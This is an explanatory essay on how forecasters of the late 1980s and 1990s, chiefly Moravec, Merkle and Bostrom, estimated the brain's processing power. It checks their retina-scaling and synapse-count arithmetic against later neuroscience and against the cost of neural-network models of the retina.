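# How forecasters of the late 1980s and 1990s estimated the brain's processing power

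## What the forecasters wanted to measure

Between 1988 and 1999, a few engineers, computer scientists and futurists tried to express the processing power of the human brain as a single number. The best known are Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist with an interest in nanotechnology; the philosopher Nick Bostrom; and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Their main results run from about 10^13 to about 10^17 operations per second. They wanted the number in order to predict how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does, and when one that fast would exist if computers kept doubling in speed.

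### Turning a speed into a date

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, set out the reasoning most plainly. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Moore's law, in the loose sense Bostrom used, is that processor speed doubles at a regular interval, which he took to be either 12 or 18 months. If the brain's processing power equals 10^14 operations per second, which was Moravec's figure, the best supercomputers needed about six more doublings to match it, and Bostrom expected this to happen between 2004 and 2008. They needed about sixteen doublings if the figure is 10^17, Bostrom's own upper estimate, which moved the expected date to 2015 or 2024.

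So a thousandfold disagreement about the brain shifted the forecast by about ten to fifteen years. A factor of ten shifted it by only three to five years, as Bostrom pointed out, which explains why the forecasters accepted such rough numbers. The assumed rate of growth could matter as much as anything they said about neurons. Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, an essay from about 1992, put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, two hundred times Moravec's later figure, and still expected a personal machine to match it by 2012. He was thinking of special-purpose neural computers. Doubling both the capacity and the speed of such a machine multiplies the connections it can process per second by four, so he expected a thousandfold gain every seven and a half years. Bostrom trusted Moore's law for perhaps fifteen years ahead, to about 2012, so the dates he gave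 for 10^17 fell after the period in which he thought the law had much predictive value.

The forecasters also had different computers in mind. Bostrom meant the best experimental supercomputer in the world, and he allowed up to another decade for AI researchers to get comparable hardware. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, thought the supercomputer date nearly irrelevant, because nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any human can do. He focused on when the same power would cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. *After Life* (Moravec 1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, had given both dates, a little over twenty years away for a supercomputer and forty for a personal computer.

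Moravec also used his estimate in a debate within AI over whether computers were already powerful enough. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, thought the computers of the early 1970s were sufficient and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec, who was working on computer vision, found that his machine could not do even that in real time, and made a first rough estimate of 10^12 switching operations per second for the brain. The computers available to AI researchers reached about 10^6, which he equated roughly with the brainpower of an insect. According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, they stayed near that level from 1960 to 1990 because the research budget for each machine fell about as fast as the price of computing.

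None of this shows that a fast enough computer would think. Merkle called the software "a major challenge", and Moravec and Kurzweil both accepted that hardware alone would not be enough. A computer would also need enough memory, but Moravec and Bostrom each argued that this would not cause a delay. Moravec estimated that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, each storing one byte, for a total of 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte for each million instructions per second, so a machine as fast as his estimate required would have about that much memory anyway. Bostrom treated speed as the quantity to forecast.

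### Neurons, impulses and synapses

The brain's signalling cells are neurons. A neuron has a cell body, branching extensions called dendrites, which mostly receive signals, and one long fibre called the axon, which carries signals away. The cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. When that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush in, and a brief spike of voltage, called a nerve impulse, travels down the axon. To a first approximation, an impulse either happens or it does not, which makes impulses tempting to count.

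The axon branches at its far end, and the branches meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. An impulse that arrives at a synapse can release a chemical into the narrow gap between the two cells. The chemical moves the receiving neuron's voltage towards or away from its threshold. Neuroscientists often summarise the size of this effect in one number, the synaptic weight, which changes with experience. The arrival of one impulse at one synapse is a synaptic event. A neuron whose axon forms thousands of synapses causes thousands of synaptic events each time it fires.

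A neuron's firing rate is the average number of impulses it sends per second, in hertz (Hz). The average rate across the whole brain is much harder to determine than the rate of a single busy cell, because many neurons are quiet at any moment.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a long survey for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith regards this much as basically settled. He cites a count of about 86 billion neurons in the adult male brain; most of the forecasters used 100 billion and a few used 10 billion. He also lists signals that the simple story leaves out, including chemicals that diffuse widely and affect whole groups of neurons, direct electrical connections between cells, and possible contributions from non-neuronal cells. The forecasters mostly ignored these, though Bostrom gave a reason. He thought the balance of chemicals, while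 crucial for a brain to work properly, holds an insignificant amount of information compared with the pattern of synapses.

The retina matters more here than any other piece of anatomy. It is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and in effect an outlying part of the brain. The lens projects an image onto it, and about 100 million light-sensitive cells respond. Intermediate layers of neurons average and compare those responses over small and large patches of the image. About a million output neurons, called ganglion cells, then send the results along their axons, which form the optic nerve. A typical ganglion cell signals a contrast, such as the difference in brightness between the centre of a patch and its surroundings, or a change over time. Physiologists could study the retina in living animals, and by the 1980s programmers had written software that picked out edges and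 motion in video. The retina was therefore the one part of the brain where someone could compare a biological process with a program that did roughly the same job.

### Four units that do not convert

An instruction is one elementary command to a processor, such as adding two whole numbers, fetching a value from memory, or jumping to another line of the program. Moravec measured computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, as digits and an exponent. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, is the usual measure for scientific computing and modern AI. Bits per second measure the flow of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Synaptic events per second measure activity in brain tissue rather than in a computer.

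Even instructions and FLOPs, which look the most similar, have no fixed conversion rate. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom compared the two across decades of computers in a 2008 study for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Machines that were faster by one measure were generally faster by the other, but FLOP/s grew somewhat more slowly than MIPS, and the ratio between them varied by at least a factor of a hundred from machine to machine. An early computer might need several instructions to multiply two decimal numbers, while a later one could finish several such multiplications in one clock cycle.

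Bits per second are a worse measure, because a computer that receives 10^14 bits per second might do one thing with each bit, a thousand things or nothing. In 1996 Robert Freitas, a writer on nanotechnology, converted bits to FLOPs by dividing by 64, the length in bits of a number in a large supercomputer. Dividing this way gives how many numbers would arrive each second, but not how much arithmetic the computer would have to do on them. A number also doesn't correspond to one FLOP, since a FLOP takes in two numbers and produces a third.

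The number of FLOPs needed to represent a synaptic event depends on neuroscience. If an arriving impulse simply adds a fixed weight to the receiving cell's voltage, one addition is enough, and the event counts as about one FLOP. If neighbouring synapses on a dendrite affect each other in complicated ways, and those complications matter for what the brain can do, the number is higher. Kurzweil, for example, counted one calculation for each signal at a connection in 1999. In 2005 he allowed a thousand for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular personality, and his total rose to 10^19 calculations per second.

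Moravec also saw that a brain's rating depends on whether a computer has to imitate the brain or the brain has to imitate a computer. He rated a brain by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour, and got 100 million MIPS. A person working through a program step by step manages less than one instruction per second. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a similar gap. Its special chips examined chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would have, but its general-purpose part ran at only about a thousand MIPS.

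Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, concluded that neither MIPS nor megaflops suited the brain and proposed two other units, synapse operations per second and the total distance that all nerve impulses travel per second. Most other forecasters wrote "operations", "ops" or "calculations". Each author decided what basic step counted as one operation, so equal figures may describe quite different amounts of computing.

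### The published figures

The mathematician John von Neumann had made a similar estimate a generation earlier, in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). He reckoned that a sensory receptor can register about 14 distinct impressions per second, counted each impression as one bit, and treated each of 10^10 nerve cells as a receptor, which gave about 10^11 bits per second. Most of his successors counted synapses instead of cells, and since each cell has thousands of synapses, this explains much of the difference between his figure and theirs. He also used the figure for a different purpose, to estimate how much memory a brain would need to keep every impulse of a lifetime (about 10^20 bits).

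Forecasters in the 1980s and 1990s used three methods to estimate the brain's processing power. The first multiplies the computing power a program needs to do the retina's job by the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's. The second multiplies the number of synapses in the brain by the average firing rate, sometimes with a further factor for the information in each impulse. The third divides the brain's power consumption by the energy a nerve impulse uses to travel a short distance.

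Merkle tried all three. Two of the other contributors, Mead and Rahul Sarpeshkar, were chip designers who worked on analog electronics modelled on nerve tissue. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Mead wanted to compare the energy efficiency of brains and digital chips rather than predict a date, and he judged the brain about a billion times more efficient. Sarpeshkar made a synapse count in 1997. Carlsmith quotes the calculations of Freitas, Sarpeshkar and Kurzweil.

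| Author and year | Method | What the author counted | Figure per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina | Computer instructions | 10^13 |
| Merkle, 1989 | Retina | Analog additions | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Merkle, 1989 | Synapses × firing rate | Synapse operations | 10^16 |
| Merkle, 1989 | Energy | Impulses travelling one millimetre | 2 × 10^15 |
| Mead, 1990 | Synapses × firing rate | "Complex operations" | 10^16 |
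| Freitas, 1996 | Synapses × firing rate | Bits, then 64-bit numbers | 10^14 bits, or about 10^12 FLOP/s |
| Sarpeshkar, 1997 | Synapses × firing rate | Synaptic operations | A few times 10^15 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina | Computer instructions | 10^14 (100 million MIPS) |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Synapses × firing rate × bits per signal | "Ops" | 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Connections × calculations per connection | Calculations | 2 × 10^16 |

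Moravec appears twice because he changed how he scaled his estimate for the retina up to the whole brain. Among later surveys, Carlsmith gives 10^14 for the 1988 book, and Sandberg and Bostrom list all of Moravec's versions at 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions per second). But in both his 1989 article and his 2004 recollections, Moravec gave the earlier figure as 10 trillion, or 10^13.

Merkle's overall estimate was 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second, which omits the low end of his own retina estimate without comment. Freitas is therefore the only author whose final figure, about 10^12, falls below the usual range. He assumed fewer synapses than anyone else in the table, then divided his result in bits by 64. His estimate before that division was 10^14, which looks ordinary.

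## Scaling up from the retina

Moravec's calculation is short enough to give in full. In the 1998 paper, Moravec started from the million or so ganglion-cell fibres in the optic nerve. He took each fibre to report about ten times a second on whether its own patch of the image contained an edge or some movement. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to get one such result from a video image. Matching the retina therefore takes

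1,000,000 fibres × 10 results per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain's volume is about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec put at about 100,000 times the retina's. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec only needed to know what the retina sends to the brain, and to have a program that produces roughly the same output. He could do this without estimating how much computing happens at a synapse, but he had to assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina.

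The number of fibres is a firmer input than the rate of ten per second. It comes from ordinary anatomy, and Merkle and Carlsmith both use the same figure, whereas the rate is a judgement about perception. Carlsmith explains that Moravec chose it in *Mind Children* (1988), which contains the longest version of the argument, because people stop being able to tell separate images apart at roughly ten frames per second. Moravec admitted in the same passage that people can still see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. So the eye evidently passes on some information faster than his figure allows, and a rate of 50 would have made his totals for the retina and the brain five times as large.

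### What an edge-detection program computes

Many ganglion cells compare the centre of a patch with its surroundings. A program can imitate one using a digital image, which is a grid of brightness values, one for each pixel. In a five-by-five-pixel patch, the program averages the 24 outer pixels and subtracts that average from the value of the middle pixel. If dark pixels have the value 20 and bright ones 80, the result is 0 for both an evenly dark wall (20 − 20) and an evenly bright one (80 − 80).

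When the patch lies across a vertical boundary, every row is 20, 20, 20, 80, 80. The 24 outer pixels add up to 1,080 and average 45, so the result is 20 − 45 = −25. If the patch moves one pixel to the right, every row becomes 20, 20, 80, 80, 80. The average rises to 55, and the result becomes 80 − 55 = +25. The result is zero where the brightness is constant and flips from negative to positive at the edge, so the program can mark an edge wherever it finds a large flip. To detect motion, it can compare the results with those from the previous frame to see whether the pattern has shifted.

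Collecting the pixel values takes nearly all the instructions. For each of the 25 pixels, a simple program calculates the value's memory address, fetches the value, adds it to a running total and checks whether any pixels remain. That makes four instructions per pixel, or 100 for the patch, plus a few more for the division, the subtraction and the comparison with a threshold. A three-by-three patch would need fewer than half as many. A bigger patch would need more, although a good programmer can reduce the count by reusing sums from neighbouring patches.

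This count illustrates the scale and is not Moravec's own tally. He based his figure on "long experience working on robot vision systems", according to a *Scientific American* passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's numbers for robot vision to be accurate. The numbers also fit what computers of the time could do. At 100 instructions per result and ten frames per second, a 1 MIPS computer can test about 1,000 points in each frame. According to Moravec, machines of that speed could follow a white line or spot in live video, while following a more complicated grey patch took about 10 MIPS.

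The comparison leaves out part of the retina's job. The vision program starts with an image of about a million points, but the retina starts with about 100 million light-sensitive cells, roughly a hundred for every ganglion cell. Just adding up 100 million values ten times a second takes a billion additions per second, as many operations as Moravec allowed for everything the retina does. The omission is defensible if the goal is to match the retina's output, because a camera with larger pixels does the same averaging without computation, but it would matter a lot to someone who wanted to copy the retina cell by cell.

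### From 10^13 to 10^14

Moravec used the same figure for the retina in 1988 and 1998, so the tenfold rise in his figure for the brain came entirely from the scaling factor. The article he adapted from *Mind Children* shows how he chose the 1988 factor. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but takes up about 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are smaller than average. Moravec picked "a compromise factor of 10,000". Multiplying the retina's 10^9 instructions per second by 10,000 gives 10^13, or ten trillion, for the brain.

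Two other sources support this. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec cited the book for estimates of a billion computations per second for the retina and ten trillion arithmetic operations per second for the brain. A description of the book that appears under the names of Truck and Moravec in the journal *Leonardo* also gives ten trillion calculations per second as the minimum robots would need to approach human equivalence.

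In his 2004 recollections, Moravec wrote that he had extrapolated to the whole brain "by neuron count" and later switched to volume. The first part can't be quite right, since neuron count alone would have given him 10^12. In the 1990s he dropped the compromise and used the volume ratio alone, which raised his estimate tenfold.

Carlsmith's figure of 10^14 for the 1988 book may come from a mislabelled source or a change of unit. Carlsmith attributes a sentence calling the brain "about 100,000 times as large as the retina" to Moravec's 1988 work, but the sentence comes from the 1998 paper. Nagle (1990), in *Building a brain, revisited*, a post to an internet discussion group on AI, cites pages 64 and 65 of *Mind Children* for a human equivalent of 10^14 bits per second. If Nagle read the book correctly, it contains both numbers, 10^13 for calculations and 10^14 for bits, and a reader who ignored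 the units could easily pick the wrong one.

In his post, Nagle also used the figure to work out what a computer as powerful as the brain would require. He divided the bits by 64, as Freitas did later, and got about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Motorola had just announced a chip that ran at 200 million FLOP/s. Nagle estimated that about 8,000 of them, filling eight cabinets and costing $32 million, would equal a brain. He agreed that nobody knew how to program such a machine to be intelligent. If he had started from Moravec's 10^13 calculations per second and counted each as one FLOP, he would have needed 50,000 chips.

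Moravec repeated the estimate several times after 1998. The details changed, but the total stayed near 10^14. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a preview of the book published as *Robot* in 1999, used almost the same words as the paper. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, raised the number of instructions per detection to "a few hundred" and scaled by weight, at 50,000 MIPS per gram of brain. The *Scientific American* version went back to "at least 100" instructions and took the brain to be 75,000 times as heavy as the retina's processing circuitry.

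| Version | Instructions per detection | Retina | Scaling factor | Brain, instructions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind Children*, 1988, as adapted in 1989 | At least 100 | 10^9 per second | 10,000 (compromise) | 10^13 |
| *The Universal Robot*, 1991 | Not given | 10^9 per second | 10,000 (implied) | 10^13 |
| The 1998 paper and *Robot*, 1999 | About 100 | 1,000 MIPS | 100,000 (volume) | 10^14 |
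| *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, 2000 | A few hundred | Over 1,000 MIPS | 75,000 (weight, implied) | Almost 10^14 |
| *Scientific American* | At least 100 | At least 1,000 MIPS | 75,000 (weight) | 10^14, in round numbers |

"At least 100" and "a few hundred" are different claims from "about 100". *Ripples and Puddles*, another of Moravec's later essays, gives "over 100 calculations". So in most versions he took a minimum for each detection, multiplied it as if it were a best guess, and rounded at the end. At 300 instructions each, ten million detections per second would come to 3,000 MIPS for the retina instead of 1,000. With a factor of 75,000, the brain would then need a little over 2 × 10^14 instructions per second. The difference is not large by the standards of the subject, and Moravec himself called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better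 emerges".

Raising the estimate for the brain tenfold had little effect on Moravec's forecast. He recalled that his 1988 book predicted 10^13 operations per second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030, while the later one predicted 10^14 in a $1,000 computer by about 2030. The new goal required a hundred times more computing per dollar, but figures from the 1990s showed that prices were falling faster than he had thought, which made up most of the difference.

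The change mattered more for supercomputers. Moravec noted that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars, creating a cluster that ran at over 10^13 operations per second. The cluster had the processing power of a human brain by the 1988 figure, but only about a tenth of that by the 1998 figure.

### Merkle's version

Merkle did a similar calculation in 1989 and referred readers to *Mind Children* for more detail. He counted analog additions instead of computer instructions. In an analog circuit, two currents that flow into the same wire add up without a program that fetches numbers from memory. Merkle assumed that comparing the centre of a patch with its surroundings takes about 100 such additions and happens about 100 times a second. He credited these figures to a private communication from Tom Binford, a computer vision researcher. Each ganglion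 cell's output then needs 10,000 additions per second, and the output of a million cells needs 10^10.

This is ten times Moravec's figure for the retina, entirely because it assumes a rate ten times as high. The gap may be even larger, because one figure counts analog additions and the other counts instructions. In the five-by-five example above, only about a quarter of the 100 instructions were additions, and the rest found and fetched the numbers. A hundred analog additions would therefore cover a patch about four times as large.

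Merkle scaled up from the retina to the brain by number of nerve cells. He took 10^8 for the retina and between 10^10 and 10^12 for the brain, so the brain was 100 to 10,000 times as large and could do 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. He called this "in good agreement" with Moravec. With 10^11 neurons in the brain, the middle of his range, Merkle's method gives 10^13, the same figure as in *Mind Children*. The agreement was partly luck, because his rate for the retina was ten times Moravec's and his scaling factor was a tenth of Moravec's.

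The range was a hundredfold wide only because Merkle used an equally wide range, taken from a single textbook, for the number of nerve cells in the brain. The modern count of about 86 billion gives a single value of about 9 × 10^12. Merkle seems to have had a similar value in mind, since he described his energy estimate of 2 × 10^15 as two orders of magnitude above the retinal one. That puts the retinal estimate at about 10^13, which is also the lower end of his overall range for the brain.

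### Neurons or volume

Bostrom relied on Moravec's 10^14 for the lower end of his own range, but he described a different calculation, which multiplies the processing capacity of a single neuron in a well-understood area by the number of neurons in the brain. By Moravec's numbers, the retina's 10^8 neurons perform 10^9 instructions per second, or 10 per neuron. Multiplying that by the brain's 10^11 neurons gives 10^12 instructions per second, a hundredth of the figure Bostrom reported.

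Bostrom also calculated that 10^14 operations per second spread over 10^11 neurons comes to 1,000 per neuron. The figure for a retinal neuron is 10 per second, so scaling by volume assumes that the average neuron in the brain does a hundred times as much computing as one in the retina because it takes up a hundred times as much space.

Moravec had already written in *Mind Children* that evolution had made the retina's neurons smaller and more tightly packed than average, and he defended the use of volume in an exchange with Anders Sandberg after the 1998 paper came out. As Carlsmith summarises it, he argued that the brain can shrink its neurons without changing the total energy and materials it uses. The reasoning seems to be that evolution could have filled the same space with many small neurons instead of a few large ones. If each small neuron did as much computing as a large one, this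 would have increased the brain's computing power without using more energy or materials, so large neurons probably do more computing each.

Sandberg replied that volumes are not comparable, because the two tissues differ in structure and constraints, and he preferred to count neurons. One such difference, according to the *Early retirement* post, is that the brain, unlike the retina, consists largely of bundles of long-distance wiring, which takes up space without doing much computing. Partly for this reason, and partly because the retina is probably well optimised and does not learn, the Foresight Institute's writer thought it fair to divide Moravec's total by ten, which gave a range of 10^13 to 10^14.

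The neuron count is also ambiguous. The usual figure of 10^8 for the retina consists mostly of light-sensitive cells, and most of those are rods, which work in dim light. Stephen Baccus, a retina researcher who spoke to Carlsmith, suggested that for bright light it might make more sense to include only the roughly five million cones among the light-sensitive cells. Both counts also include some tens of millions of other neurons. Leaving out the rods makes the retina's count several times smaller, so Carlsmith uses a range of 1,000 to 10,000 for the neuron ratio.

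The best support for a large scaling factor comes from synapse counts, which Moravec didn't use for this purpose. The chip designer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that the retina has about a billion synapses, or about 10 per neuron. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15, or at least 1,000 per neuron. If computing happens mainly at synapses, the average brain neuron would do at least a hundred times as much as a retinal one, and the right factor would be 100,000 to 1,000,000. But this conclusion depends entirely on Sarpeshkar's estimate for the retina, and Carlsmith could not tell where that figure came from.

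### The size of the retina

Moravec's descriptions of the retina imply different volumes, and none of them gives a brain-to-retina ratio of 100,000 without further assumptions or rounding. In 1998 he described a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre at that thickness is 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is 30,000 times as large. A ratio of 100,000 requires an area of about a third of a square centimetre. In 2000 he described a patch two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick. The brain is about 48,000 times as large if the patch is round, and about 38,000 times if it is square. The same essay's figure of 50,000 MIPS per gram implies a retina of only 0.02 grams, the weight he also gave in *Scientific American*. That weight produces the ratio of 75,000, which he rounded up.

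These differences are only twofold or threefold, and Moravec was working only to the nearest factor of ten. Sarpeshkar's estimate of the retina's size is a bigger problem. Carlsmith quotes him as giving it an area of 2,500 square millimetres and an average thickness of 0.16 millimetres. Its volume would then be 0.4 cubic centimetres and its weight 0.4 grams, twenty times Moravec's figure. By that estimate, the brain is only about 4,000 times the size of the retina, and Moravec's method gives 4 × 10^12.

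Simple geometry suggests that Sarpeshkar overestimated the size of the retina and Moravec underestimated it. A human eyeball is about 2.4 centimetres across, so its surface area is about 18 square centimetres. Sarpeshkar's retina, at 25 square centimetres, is too large to fit inside. Moravec's, at one square centimetre, would cover about a twentieth of the surface, but a real retina lines more than half of the inside of the eye. An area of about 11 square centimetres is more realistic. At Sarpeshkar's thickness, a retina of that area has a volume of just under 0.2 cubic centimetres, which gives a brain-to-retina ratio of about 8,500. Even at a tenth of a millimetre, the smallest thickness that Moravec gave, the ratio stays below 15,000. Moravec's later figure of 0.02 grams covers only the "processing circuitry", so he may have left out the light-sensitive cells, but those are not nearly heavy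 enough to explain the difference.

Scaling by volume from a realistic retina gives roughly 10^13 instructions per second, very close to Moravec's 1988 estimate, which was a compromise between scaling by volume and scaling by neuron count. The increase to 10^14 in the 1990s depended on assuming a retina about ten times too small.

The table applies each possible factor to Moravec's estimate of 10^9 instructions per second for the retina. The ratios for energy and synapses are Carlsmith's, based on Sarpeshkar's data.

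| Basis for scaling | Brain-to-retina ratio | Brain, instructions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, including all light-sensitive cells | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Volume or weight, with Sarpeshkar's retina | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Volume, with a retina of 11 square centimetres | 8,500 | 8.5 × 10^12 |
| Neurons, leaving out the rods | Up to 10,000 | Up to 10^13 |
| Moravec's 1988 compromise | 10,000 | 10^13 |
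| Weight, with Moravec's retina | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10^13 |
| Volume, as Moravec stated it | 100,000 | 10^14 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

The results differ by a factor of a thousand, although they all start from the same estimate of the retina's computation. If Bostrom had scaled up by the number of neurons, as he described, he would have had to conclude that the fastest supercomputer of 1997, at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, already had more processing power than a human brain. With the highest synapse ratio, supercomputers would still have needed between nine and ten doublings in speed, which would have taken until 2007 at one doubling a year, or until 2012 at one every eighteen months.

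## Whether the retina can stand for the whole brain

Every whole-brain total scaled up from Moravec's figure of 10^9 instructions per second for the retina depends on two of his assumptions. He assumed that detecting edges and motion is nearly all the retina does, and that the rest of the brain does a similar amount of computing for its size. If the retina does more than he allowed for, all the totals are too low by the same factor. Even with an accurate figure for the retina, the totals would be wrong if the rest of the brain works differently.

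### What else the retina computes

In 1998 Moravec described the signals in the optic nerve as "a million edge and motion detections". Neuroscientists now sort ganglion cells into many types, each responding to a different feature of the image, and the number of types depends on the species. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) gives at least 32 for the mouse and 23 to 32 for the macaque monkey. *Cell-type specific repertoire of responses to natural scenes* (Kling, Brackbill and colleagues, 2025) reports that anatomists can distinguish 20 or more types by shape in primates, and its recordings cover 936 macaque cells of 12 types. For humans, the retina researcher E.J. Chichilnisky suggested about 20 in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020* (2020).

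Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, lists computations that go well beyond Moravec's two. Some ganglion cells respond to an object moving in one direction but not in the opposite one. Others fire when an object moves differently from its background and stay silent when the whole scene shifts, as it does whenever the eye moves. Some respond more strongly to an approaching surface than to a receding one, and some fire near the leading edge of a moving object, which makes up for the slowness of the light-sensitive cells. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* (2024) adds a colour-sensitive type in the mouse. People may not have all of these cell types. Direction-selective cells are common in mice, but *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* (2022) describes only a candidate population in the macaque.

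The variety of ganglion cell types weakens Moravec's estimate less than it might seem to. Each cell belongs to one type, so the million fibres he counted already include every type, and discovering new ones doesn't raise the number of results per second. It matters only if the new types need many more than 100 instructions for each result. Four types, the midget and parasol cells, also make up 50–70% of ganglion cells in primates, according to *Visual properties of human retinal ganglion cells* (2021), and almost all of those serving the sharp centre of vision.

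Meister argues that most of the known computations come from a single circuit with different settings. Between the light-sensitive cells and the ganglion cells lie bipolar cells, each of which takes a weighted sum of the light that has recently fallen on a small patch. The synapse from a bipolar cell to a ganglion cell tends to pass on positive results and block negative ones. In its simplest form, the ganglion cell's response is

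G = w₁N(B₁) + w₂N(B₂) + …,

where B is the result from one bipolar cell, w is the weight of its connection, and N(B) equals B if B is positive and zero otherwise.

Suppose a ganglion cell has two such inputs with weights of 1, and a fine striped pattern shifts so that one patch gets 30 units more light and the other 30 units less. The synapses block the negative result, so the cell's response is 30 + 0 = 30. If they passed it on, the changes would cancel (30 − 30 = 0) and the cell would not respond to the shift. This circuit explains cells in the cat's retina that had puzzled physiologists by firing whenever the light within their patch was rearranged, even when the total stayed the same. A direction-selective cell also needs an inhibitory signal that arrives slightly late from cells on one side.

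A program can block a negative number with a single comparison, so the variety of features that the retina extracts alone is no reason to expect an enormous amount of computation. But Moravec allowed 100 instructions for one simple comparison of a patch with its surroundings, and a ganglion cell that combines dozens of such comparisons would need more.

### What neural-network models of the retina cost

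Neuroscientists now have programs that predict when real ganglion cells will fire, which Moravec lacked. Maheswaranathan, Stephen Baccus and colleagues trained a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, on recordings from salamander retinas. The stimuli were black-and-white natural scenes that jittered and jumped to imitate eye movements. Carlsmith reports a correlation of over 0.7 between predicted and actual responses. The highest achievable correlation is about 0.8, because a real cell doesn't respond identically when it receives the same stimulus twice.

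Baccus supplied the cost of running the network in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020). Its input is the last 40 frames of a 50-by-50-pixel video, each lasting 10 milliseconds. The first layer has eight filters, and each filter covers 15 by 15 pixels in all 40 frames. Applying a filter once takes 9,000 multiplications, 9,000 additions and one operation to set a negative result to zero. The network does this at 36 × 36 = 1,296 positions, so the first layer takes

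18,001 × 1,296 × 8 = 1.87 × 10^8 operations.

The second layer adds about 10^7 operations, and the third adds about 10^4 for each ganglion cell. Repeating these calculations a hundred times a second takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s.

Predicting the activity of a single salamander cell takes twenty times as much computation as Moravec estimated for the entire human retina. But many cells can share most of that computation, since only the network's last layer has to grow as cells are added. Baccus calculated that the same network could predict 2,500 cells, one for each pixel of the input, with 2.24 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or about 10^7 per cell. Carlsmith multiplied this by a million ganglion cells and got 10^13 FLOP/s for the retina. He also considered a different kind of network, which Batty and colleagues trained on primate cells in 2017 and which captured about 80% of the variation that any model could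 explain. It needs about 10^8 FLOP/s for one cell. Carlsmith assumed that cells could share none of this computation, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

In 2010 Rahul Sarpeshkar, the chip designer who estimated the retina's synapses, arrived at a much lower figure of roughly 10^10 FLOP/s by counting one multiplication per synapse twelve times a second. The table scales each figure up to the whole brain using either Moravec's 1988 factor of 10,000 or the full range of factors that Carlsmith considers.

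| Basis for the retina | Per ganglion cell, per second | Whole retina, per second | Brain, at 10,000 times | Brain, at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's edge and motion detection | 10^3 instructions | 10^9 | 10^13 | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Sarpeshkar's synapse count | 10^4 FLOPs | 10^10 | 10^14 | 10^13 to 10^16 |
| Convolutional network, shared by 2,500 cells | 10^7 FLOPs | 10^13 | 10^17 | 10^16 to 10^19 |
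| Batty and colleagues' network | 10^8 FLOPs | 10^14 | 10^18 | 10^17 to 10^20 |

Taken at face value, the networks would put the brain's processing power at or above the highest estimates of the 1990s. Carlsmith treats them as only weak evidence for that, mainly because nobody designed them to minimize computation. The convolutional network's first layer shows how much the operation count can depend on the implementation. Its filters have a separate weight for each of 225 pixels at each of 40 moments. If a filter could be split into one pattern in space and one pattern over time, the program could apply the spatial pattern once to each new frame (450 operations) and then combine the 40 stored results (80 operations). That would take 530 operations instead of 18,000. A filter that didn't split exactly into one pair might need two or three, which would still take far fewer operations.

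Later work also suggests that the networks were bigger than they had to be. In *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations*, Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec (2025) rebuilt the convolutional network and compared it with designs whose internal state changes continuously over time. The continuous designs had a fifth to an eighth as many adjustable weights. Their average error in the predicted firing rate was smaller, but they were worse at timing the peaks of activity, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.57, against 0.57 to 0.59 for the convolutional network. The reduction in weights doesn't give a new FLOP/s figure, because it doesn't measure the number of operations. Virgili and Marre think that networks of at least three layers are probably necessary to model responses to moving natural scenes, but add that other kinds of model sometimes predict just as well.

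A network can also match the retina's output without computing it the way the retina does. Virgili and Marre give the example of ganglion cells that respond when one flash is missing from a regular series. Researchers inspected a deep network that reproduced this response and proposed that the response arose from several types of bipolar cell converging on one ganglion cell. Researchers later traced the correct timing to a different cell, whose inhibitory synapses weaken with use.

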